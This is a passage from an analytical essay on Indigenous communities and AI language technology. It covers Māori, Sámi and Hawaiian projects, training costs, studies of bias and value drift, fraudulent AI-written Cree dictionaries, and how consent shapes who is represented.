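Other researchers have shown how much the amount of data matters for Sámi languages. Gamboni (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Kildin Sami*, adapted Whisper with less than half an hour of recordings, and the best version still got 68.55% of words wrong. By contrast, *Towards large-scale speech foundation models for a low-resource minority language* describes training on 22,400 hours of Northern Sámi from Finnish radio and television archives. This is more than four times as much as Te Hiku's collection, and the first stage of training did not need transcripts. But permission from a national broadcaster would not amount to collective consent from the Sámi.

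A synthetic voice needs much less data. Hiovain-Asikainen, Kjærstad and colleagues built one for South Sámi, which has only 500 to 600 speakers, using only archive recordings from 1989 to 1993 (*The world's first South Sámi TTS*). Small peoples may often have to rely on such recordings, which raises the same doubt about individual consent as Te Hiku's radio archive.

### Reviewing Hawaiian school tests

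A community can also govern how it uses a model that somebody else built. Hawaiian immersion schools use a standardised test called the Kaiapuni Assessment of Educational Outcomes (KĀʻEO). The questions are entirely in Hawaiian, and most of the statisticians who analyse the results cannot read them. They can see that strong pupils keep getting a question wrong, but they cannot tell why. The people who write the questions know Hawaiian but are not statisticians, and translating secure questions for outside analysts would break the programme's confidentiality rules.

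*Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann, 2025) describes an attempt to bridge this gap in October 2025. Staff had 58 language arts, mathematics and science questions with poor statistics. They loaded the questions, test results and 50 to 70 reference documents per subject into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents a user supplies. NotebookLM drafted explanations of what had gone wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no direct access to the secure test material, then turned these into six plain-language briefs for the question writers.

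The tools were most useful for finding structural problems. For example, they showed that some supposedly simple mathematics questions required pupils to do several calculations in a row before choosing an answer. The briefs recommended splitting these questions into parts, and the programme added this advice to its guidelines.

The AI was worse at Hawaiian itself. In the language arts analysis, it treated some grammatical constructions as likely errors, although Hawaiian speakers regard them as signs of skill. KĀʻEO staff noticed this and left those results out of the training for question writers. Otherwise, teachers might have made the test more like English while trying to make it fairer.

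Programme staff had to approve each brief before it reached the writers, which gave the programme a veto over the output. All six briefs passed review without major changes, but the programme was assessing its own experiment, and one reviewer had also operated the tools. Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann do not yet know whether the revised questions work better.

### What communities still borrow

*Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for the Hula language of Papua New Guinea and proposes a five-level scale for such projects, from consulting a community to letting it govern the work. The platform is meant to reach the top level. Members of the community, which has about 10,000 speakers, translate sentences and record speech, and elders review the results. So far, the platform only collects data for future translation and speech models. A community that builds a model may govern the data completely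 and still depend on outsiders for everything else the model needs.

| Project | What the community or its institution contributes | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's recogniser | Recordings, transcripts, tests and a computing site | At first a trained Mozilla model, later Google's Conformer design and Nvidia's software |
| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | One speaker's recordings and knowledge of the dialect | Open-source voice software, Google's gift and a year of hosting |
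| Sámi image models | Images and knowledge of Sámi clothing and crafts | The weights of Juggernaut XL, an image generator |
| Hawaiian test reviews | Questions, guidelines and final approval | NotebookLM and Claude, on their makers' servers |

Te Hiku's newer recogniser uses Nvidia's implementation of Conformer, a model design by Google researchers. Because a design contains no data, Te Hiku could have trained the recogniser from random weights using only its own recordings, though Leoni and colleagues do not specify whether it did. According to Nvidia, the software Te Hiku uses also comes with pretrained models, and a team that starts from one of them benefits from whatever recordings Nvidia trained it on.

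The Sámi models, for example, build on Juggernaut XL, a version of Stable Diffusion, the image generator in Getty Images' London case. They therefore rely on pictures used without their makers' permission. Borrowed weights don't have to come from scraped data, however. The Mozilla model that Te Hiku started from had been trained in English partly on recordings of volunteers reading aloud.

A hosted service leaves the community with the least control. The Hawaiian programme could delete its NotebookLM sessions and opt out of having its data used to train Claude, but it could not keep the models running, and Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than two weeks after the review ended. The programme can repeat its procedure with a newer model, but it will have to check again which parts of Hawaiian grammar that model gets wrong.

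### Could a community build a general language model?

Keegan's longer-term plan is for each iwi, such as Maniapoto or Tūhoe, to own a language model trained on its own people's speech. IEEE Spectrum suggests that the voice project shows the necessary infrastructure exists, but this seems too optimistic. A synthetic voice has to learn how one person pronounces written words, which takes a few hours of speech. A general language model also has to learn grammar, facts and how to follow instructions, nearly all of it from enormous amounts of text.

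At 150 words a minute, Katipa's recordings contain about 70,000 words, fewer than many novels. Te Hiku's 5,000 hours would contain about 45 million words, or perhaps 70 million tokens. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* cites Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200,000 times as many. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens of training text for each weight, so Te Hiku's entire collection would support a language model with 3.5 million weights, less than a tenth the size of the smallest Whisper model. Repeating the text several times during training would allow a somewhat larger model, but still one far smaller than a modern chatbot.

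Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Meta used 16,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each for the largest Llama 3.1, or at least $400 million worth. But a model with seven billion weights needs far less. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so two trillion tokens would require

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 2,000,000,000,000 = 8.4 × 10²² calculations

If a rented chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second, this takes about 58,000 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that costs about $175,000, which a project with Papa Reo's budget could easily afford. Salaries, failed runs and data preparation would cost more, but the harder problem is finding two trillion tokens that people have agreed to contribute.

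The developers of two models released in 2025 took some account of permission when choosing training data. Researchers working with EleutherAI, a non-profit group, collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, called the Common Pile. They used it to train Comma, a model with seven billion weights that performed about as well as Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 from 2023. Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens covering more than 1,000 languages, and removed pages from sites that had opted out. Training its largest version took around six million chip-hours, which would cost about $18 million at about $3 per chip-hour.

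Neither model meets the standard of collective consent, because open licences and missing opt-outs do not record a people's decision. The Common Pile also includes YouTube transcripts that its compilers produced with Whisper. Still, Comma suggests that a developer could build a modest general model, mostly in English, from text whose authors had chosen to share it, and let each people add its own language later on terms it sets.

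Until somebody does this, a community will probably have to adapt an existing open model. The Waikato researchers tried this on ordinary graphics cards, with models available up to mid-2024, and mostly failed. One model wrote *tngata* for *tāngata* ("people") because its software could not handle the mark for a long vowel. A version of Llama 2 generated the claim, in Māori, that the Treaty of Waitangi was an agreement between the governments of India and Asia. Another model translated questions instead of answering them.

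Poor training data was one likely cause. The team had little conversational Māori data, so it translated part of an English dataset with Google Translate. It also used government documents from a web crawl, theses, historical newspapers and a Māori Bible. Even a project about Māori data sovereignty could not find enough text that Māori had clearly agreed to provide. *Towards a More Inclusive AI* (Paul, Buckchash and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attempt to build a language model for Sámi, likewise calls it an "ultra low resource" language.

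The newest commercial models would be a much better starting point if their makers allowed it. ChatGPT and Claude now write fluent standard Māori, according to IEEE Spectrum, but they learned it from text and audio that developers scraped without permission. A community that looks for the open model with the best Māori is therefore likely to choose one trained on a lot of Māori material taken without consent.

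A community could also give a model documents to consult without changing its weights. Software searches the community's archive for passages related to a question, and the model uses them to answer. NotebookLM works similarly. The archive can stay on the community's computers if the model runs there too, and withdrawing a document only requires deleting it from the archive and the search index. In the Waikato tests, one 12-billion-weight model from Nvidia and the French company Mistral gave reasonable answers in Māori about a journal article. Most of the others repeated themselves or replied that they did not know. Part of the problem was that the search software had been designed for more common languages. A community could fix this with a model far smaller than a chatbot.

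The community still depends on a model trained on scraped data for grammar and general knowledge. Refusing to use such a model would not undo the scraping, and it could deprive a small people of useful tools. But a community that uses one should tell its contributors that they are consenting only to the use of what they supply. It may also want something in return from the company that built the model. The community partners in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a Meta project that paid native speakers for new recordings, asked large technology companies to reinvest in creating and looking after the language data they use.

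## Whose values a model represents when communities refuse or take part

Te Hiku Media owned its speech recogniser, so it could hold the model back when it misspelled northern Māori. But most Indigenous people will probably use models owned by large companies, and outsiders will use the same models to learn about Indigenous people. If a people refuses to contribute material, such a model may repeat what outsiders have written about them, but contributing may make hardly any difference.

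### Four ways to fail a people

Suppose a Māori family asks a chatbot, in Māori, whether to sell land it has held for generations. The chatbot might write bad Māori, which is a lack of language skill. It might misstate the history of the family's iwi or the law on Māori land, which is a lack of accuracy. It might get the language and facts right but treat the land only as an asset and recommend whatever pays best. That is a problem with its values, meaning the positions its answers take on questions people disagree about. Or it might include a chant that the iwi reserves for certain occasions, which ignores the iwi's limits on sharing it.

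Progress on one of these does not guarantee progress on the others. Accuracy can conflict with respect for limits, because an accurate account of a secret rite does more harm than a garbled one.

A model's fluency in a language is weak evidence of whose values it expresses. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an earlier study of sixteen models, some trained only on Arabic, which favoured Western references even when the prompt was explicitly about an Arab setting. Of the Arabic sources examined in that study, Arabic Wikipedia had the strongest Western bias. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) adds that multilingual models trained mainly on English tend to process meaning internally through English, whatever language they write in. A model that learned an Indigenous language mostly from Bible translations could likewise write it well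 while expressing a missionary's values.

Researchers can separate language skill from knowledge by asking a model the same question in two languages. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested 79 models on cultural questions in local languages and in English, and had people check which questions needed local knowledge. If a model answers a question correctly only in English, it has the knowledge but lacks skill in the local language.

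### What each stage of training changes

| | Pretraining data | Filtering | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language skill | Supply most of it | Can discard a small language that software mislabels | Can improve it if there are enough good examples |
| Accuracy | Supply facts and errors, often from outsiders | Can remove false pages, but also good ones | Can correct particular errors or teach the model to admit ignorance |
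| Values | Supply many views, in proportions nobody chose | Changes those proportions | Often determines which views the model expresses |
| Limits | May include restricted material | Can keep it out if someone identifies it | Can teach the model to decline, but the material stays in the weights |

Filters meant to remove abusive text can also remove text that mentions particular groups of people. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that block unsafe requests and answers in a finished product) on sentences from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl. A filter based on a list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from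 the wider sample and would have kept 88.5% of the material that the filters flagged.

The comparison between regions covered only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so it does not show what share of all mentions a developer would lose. A word list flags only text that contains its words, so most of these sentences probably came from pages with sexual content. The comparison also grouped mentions by region, so the result for Central America does not describe any particular people. But a word list cannot distinguish pornography from a Maya midwife's advice on breastfeeding, and a developer who relies on one may discard both.

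### How models portray Indigenous peoples

Misrepresentation is easiest to see in image generators. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion for 25 pictures per prompt of people from 16 countries doing everyday activities such as cooking or flying. They scored each picture on how closely it resembled a plain portrait of a person from the same country. A score near 1 means that adding the activity to the prompt barely changed the picture. The United States, Britain and Australia averaged 0.40, while the other 13 countries averaged 0.74. Papua New Guinea, where most people are Indigenous, scored highest, at 0.88, because the generator kept producing shirtless people in face paint, even on a flight.

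When Ghosh and colleagues added the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians, feathered headgear appeared whatever the people were doing, even when the prompt asked for caps. Pictures of Americans "in Parliament" showed them sitting in a chamber, while those of Indigenous Americans showed them sitting around a fire. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and acknowledge that they could not identify details specific to particular peoples. Both image generators date from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

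A language model can also treat a people unfavourably while reproducing few specific stereotypes about it. In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 85 Indian identities, including 19 tribes, using 20,000 hand-checked scenarios. In one, a scholarship board must choose between a Gond candidate, from a large tribal people, and a Marathi one. Compared with major regional groups, the models matched tribes more readily with bad events than with good ones. Yet they linked tribes to known stereotypes less often than they did castes or religions. Nawale and colleagues take this as a sign that tribes are underrepresented in the models. Their list of stereotypes, which 22 annotators compiled, may also have fitted tribes less well.

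*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) distinguishes erasure by omission from erasure by oversimplification. The feathered headgear is an example of oversimplification, and the Indian tribes may be one of omission. *IndoBias* (2026) describes a similar contrast in Indonesia, where stereotypes about the Javanese are well documented, while hundreds of smaller communities in Papua, Borneo and elsewhere suffer from "invisibility bias". The direction of bias also changed with the test language, so a developer who tests only in English may miss it.

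It matters who decides what counts as a misrepresentation. For *TALES* (2025), members of Indian communities helped define the categories of error and then marked 540 model-written stories. They found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories, with more in those written in Indian languages. *LIBRA* (2025), which tests for bias in New Zealand, starts from 367,384 news articles and broadcast transcripts. These sources include Māori words that have entered local English and are scarce in training data, but the media may describe Māori differently from how Māori would describe themselves.

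### Whose survey answers models resemble

To measure a model's values, researchers usually give it survey questions and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early study of five GPT models, whose answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later of these models to answer as someone from a given country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries.

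A developer's nationality does not seem to determine whose values a model represents. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten American and ten Chinese models with survey answers from both countries, and reports that American values persist in the Chinese models. One weakness of this method is that rewording a question or its answer options can noticeably change a model's answer, according to evidence cited in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026).

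None of this shows whether a model's answers resemble those of Māori or Sámi people. The latest World Values Survey, which many of these studies use, covers 66 countries with more than 1,000 people in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). If a people makes up 1% of a country, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of its members, too few to estimate their people's views. The survey's organisers translate it into languages that at least 15% of a country's population speak as a first language. Māori, the Sámi languages and every Indigenous language in Canada are well below that threshold.

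Newer tests have the same gap. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) covers recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only in seven of the world's most widely spoken languages. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) comes closer by comparing models with people of different social backgrounds within European countries. To make a similar comparison for an Indigenous people, researchers would need to survey enough of its members, preferably using the people's own questions, since a standard questionnaire may not cover topics such as what the living owe their ancestors. First Nations have experience running such surveys, and OCAP came out of one.

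### How fine-tuning changes a model's values

Developers usually begin fine-tuning by training the model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama and Qwen models through both stages with 550 questions on 11 disputed topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. The choice between two popular datasets changed the values a small Llama model expressed on immigration. Training on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model reached that level after about 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, barely raised the probability of a neutral answer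 but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

Preference optimisation usually changed the model's positions much less, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues made pairs with clearly different values, preference optimisation could change those positions, though the result depended on the method.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture of opinions directly. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built training sets in which anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers came from the first group. Their score for a trained model is

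Agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ is the same count for the second group. Suppose a model gives the first group's answer to 70 questions, the second group's to 20 and some other answer to 10. Its score is 70/(70 + 20), or about 0.78. If only 60% of its training answers came from the first group, the model has amplified the imbalance.

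All three models that Liu and colleagues tested shifted this way on subjects the training had covered, and shifted less on other subjects. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture in the data.

The order of training also matters. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set removed a model's existing lean towards one group. DPO, a common kind of preference optimisation, left most of the lean in place when the set was balanced, and it returned a strongly leaning model to the middle only when a clear majority of the examples came from the other group. If a developer consults a people only at the last stage, that people may need far more examples to have the same effect.

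Values also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on a larger model's answers to 5,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge or everyday reasoning, and the smaller models picked up some of the larger model's political, educational or religious leanings. A community that adapts an open model may therefore inherit values from any other model that the open model's developer used to generate training data.

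These experiments used American groups, multiple-choice questions and fairly small models. No published study appears to test whether models trained on consented data express different values from models trained on scraped data. Consent alone does not change a model's weights, because the same recording has the same effect in training whether or not anyone agreed to its use. Any difference would come from what people include, correct or withhold when asked. Researchers could measure it by training two otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text about one people, one on scraped text and the other on text chosen by that people, and comparing the models' answers with its members' own.

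### Does a people lose either way?

The dilemma rests on four premises:

1. If a people withholds its material, outsiders' accounts of it remain in the training data.
2. Those accounts represent the people worse than its own material would.
3. If it contributes, it loses control over how others use the model.
4. Its contribution is too small to change what the model says.

The first premise is nearly always true, since even a model retrained without a people's files still learns from what others have written about them. But refusing makes the model worse only to the extent that the people's material would have improved it, so a people with little material online may lose almost nothing by refusing.

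The second premise is often true, though some outsiders write carefully and a people's own journalists also publish on the open web. The portrayal studies do not prove that outsiders' accounts cause the errors, because the researchers did not trace the errors to particular training data. The third premise is true once a developer publishes the weights, but not if the agreement lets a people keep the model on its own servers.

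The fourth premise is the weakest. Volume matters much in pretraining, where even Te Hiku's entire speech collection would be a tiny share of the data. In fine-tuning, a people's share of the examples on one subject may matter more than its share of the whole dataset. Liu and colleagues shifted their models' political answers with fewer than 5,000 reworded questions, and the amplification persisted when they mixed in unrelated tasks. A few thousand examples that Māori wrote about land could therefore have a large effect on a model's answers about land, as long as the developer included few other examples on that subject.

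The same effect can work against a small people. If 90 of every 100 examples about land express someone else's view, a model that amplifies the majority view will give the Māori view in fewer than 10 of every 100 direct answers. A small set of examples is also unlikely to teach a model a language or a long history, and will have less influence on subjects it doesn't cover.

Adding good text may also do more than removing bad text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that filtering out other discussion of AI helped only marginally once developers had added positive synthetic text about AI to a model's training. If this also holds for text about peoples, a people could improve a model more by supplying accounts it approves of than by having outsiders' accounts removed. Researchers would have to test that, since a people's history is a very different subject from AI.

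A people can therefore choose something between full participation and refusal. It could withhold its recordings and stories but give the developer a small set of example answers, corrections and subjects to avoid. For preference optimisation, it should pair each answer it approves with a fluent one that expresses different values, since pairs that differ only in style would do little to change the model's values. It would still need a contract to stop the developer from dropping the examples when training its next model.

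A people could also write its own tests and keep them private. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) criticises SimpleQA, a popular test of factual knowledge, for treating English-language archives as the standard and leaving out oral tradition. It advises evaluators to ask, among other things, who wrote the questions and whether the communities concerned have reviewed them. A people's own test could check both that a model gets the people's public history right and that it declines to describe a restricted ceremony, a refusal that an ordinary test would mark as wrong.

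### False dictionaries

When little reliable text in a language is available, anyone can fill the gap with false text. A book called *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives* appeared on Amazon under the name Thomas Bear, supposedly a distinguished expert. APTN News reported in *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* that its journalists could find no trace of him. Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree teacher, found that most of the words in the sample pages were wrong or invented. Cree does not really have adjectives, the book's supposed subject. Three AI detectors rated the introduction as entirely machine-written, although such detectors make mistakes.

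Similar books covered other languages, including Ojibwe, Inuktitut and Yurok. According to Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, the supposed author's name and community changed with the language. Smithsonian Magazine describes AI-written guides to Abenaki that contained words that are not Abenaki.

*AI*, a report from the University of Alberta, describes how Arppe checked the first entries in the Plains Cree books. Of eight verbs, five were entirely wrong, two were close and one was roughly right. Three of seven nouns were entirely wrong, including *amisk*, which means "beaver" but appeared as "time". Arppe first feared that someone had scraped the university's own dictionary. But when he asked ChatGPT for common Cree words, it produced a similar mix of right and wrong translations. It correctly translated *mīcisow* as "to eat" in one answer, but as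 "good" in another.

A crawler could copy the sample pages, and a model trained on them could produce more false Cree for later books. There is no public evidence that this has happened with these titles. But a developer's usual checks might well miss the false Cree, since text that looks like Cree may pass a language detector and few developers employ anyone who can read the language. Ghosh and colleagues similarly planned to blur the pictures in the public version of their paper so that developers would not train on the stereotypes it criticises.

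Refusal can make this problem worse. Suppose a crawler finds 900,000 words of real text in a language and 100,000 words of false text, so 10% is false. If the community then withdraws 600,000 words, the false share rises to 25%. The community could prevent this without sharing its own text by sending developers a list of fraudulent titles to exclude, although somebody has to keep the list up to date. After APTN contacted Amazon, the company removed the Cree adjectives book and several others, but similar ones stayed on sale and the Ojibwe series returned under new listings.

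Newer models may write much better Cree, but the old books will still be wrong. Pine and the two language organisations warn that false information disproportionately harms languages with few fluent speakers. A beginner may have nobody nearby to correct a mistranslation of *amisk*, which means "beaver".

### Who takes part

A developer that obtains consent still hears mainly from people who are inclined to give it. Suppose half of a people's members favour sharing its stories widely and half want to restrict them. If 80% of the first half contribute but only 10% of the second, about 89% of the contributors will favour wide sharing. A model fine-tuned on their opinions would misrepresent the people as a whole, even though every contributor had consented, and it might favour wide sharing even more strongly than the contributors do.

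The same thing can happen between peoples. Those with a broadcaster, a university or a paid language office can negotiate, while others may refuse only because nobody has time to read the proposal. If a developer then uses the first group's answers to represent "Indigenous values", it leaves out the second group's values. Developers should therefore record whose values each set of examples represents and avoid applying it more widely. A people's own institutions could also ask members who refuse to contribute stories whether they would still say which subjects the model should avoid.

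### Being included and being absent

In *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, Park and Gio Lugo Miole (2026) argue that Indigenous people should be treated as rights-holders who help create AI systems, rather than as data points. The case for inclusion is strongest where people already depend on the technology. If a clinic or school uses a model that works badly in Northern Sámi, Sámi patients and pupils get a worse service, including those who had no say in the decision not to take part.

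This is a good reason for developers to ask and pay for the material they need, but it does not entitle them to take it when a community refuses. Fair service also mostly requires language skill and accuracy about public matters. For example, a clinic's chatbot can explain a prescription in Sámi without being trained on family stories.

Other people reasonably prefer to be left out. Danielle Boyer, whose team makes small robots for youth language classes, told Smithsonian Magazine that Indigenous languages "need to be learned from people", and the team turns down individuals who want to buy a robot. *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025) takes its title from a Hawaiian teacher's distrust, but it argues for creating AI together with Indigenous communities. Ghosh and colleagues, who documented the feathered headgear, deliberately did not recommend collecting more Indigenous data, because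 they consider such advice extractive given how data collection has harmed marginalised people.

Withholding data does not stop a model from answering questions about a people, because it will draw on other sources. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model to say that it has no reliable account and to direct users to the people's own institutions. This is better than giving no response, which users might take to mean that the people no longer exists. The restriction should cover only what the people has a good claim to restrict, so that a member can still get answers about land law or a council's spending.

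An undecided community has a reason to stay out of training data, because it can usually join later but cannot recall published weights. If the last fluent speakers are old, they may die before the community decides, but it can record them now, on its own terms, and decide about training afterwards.
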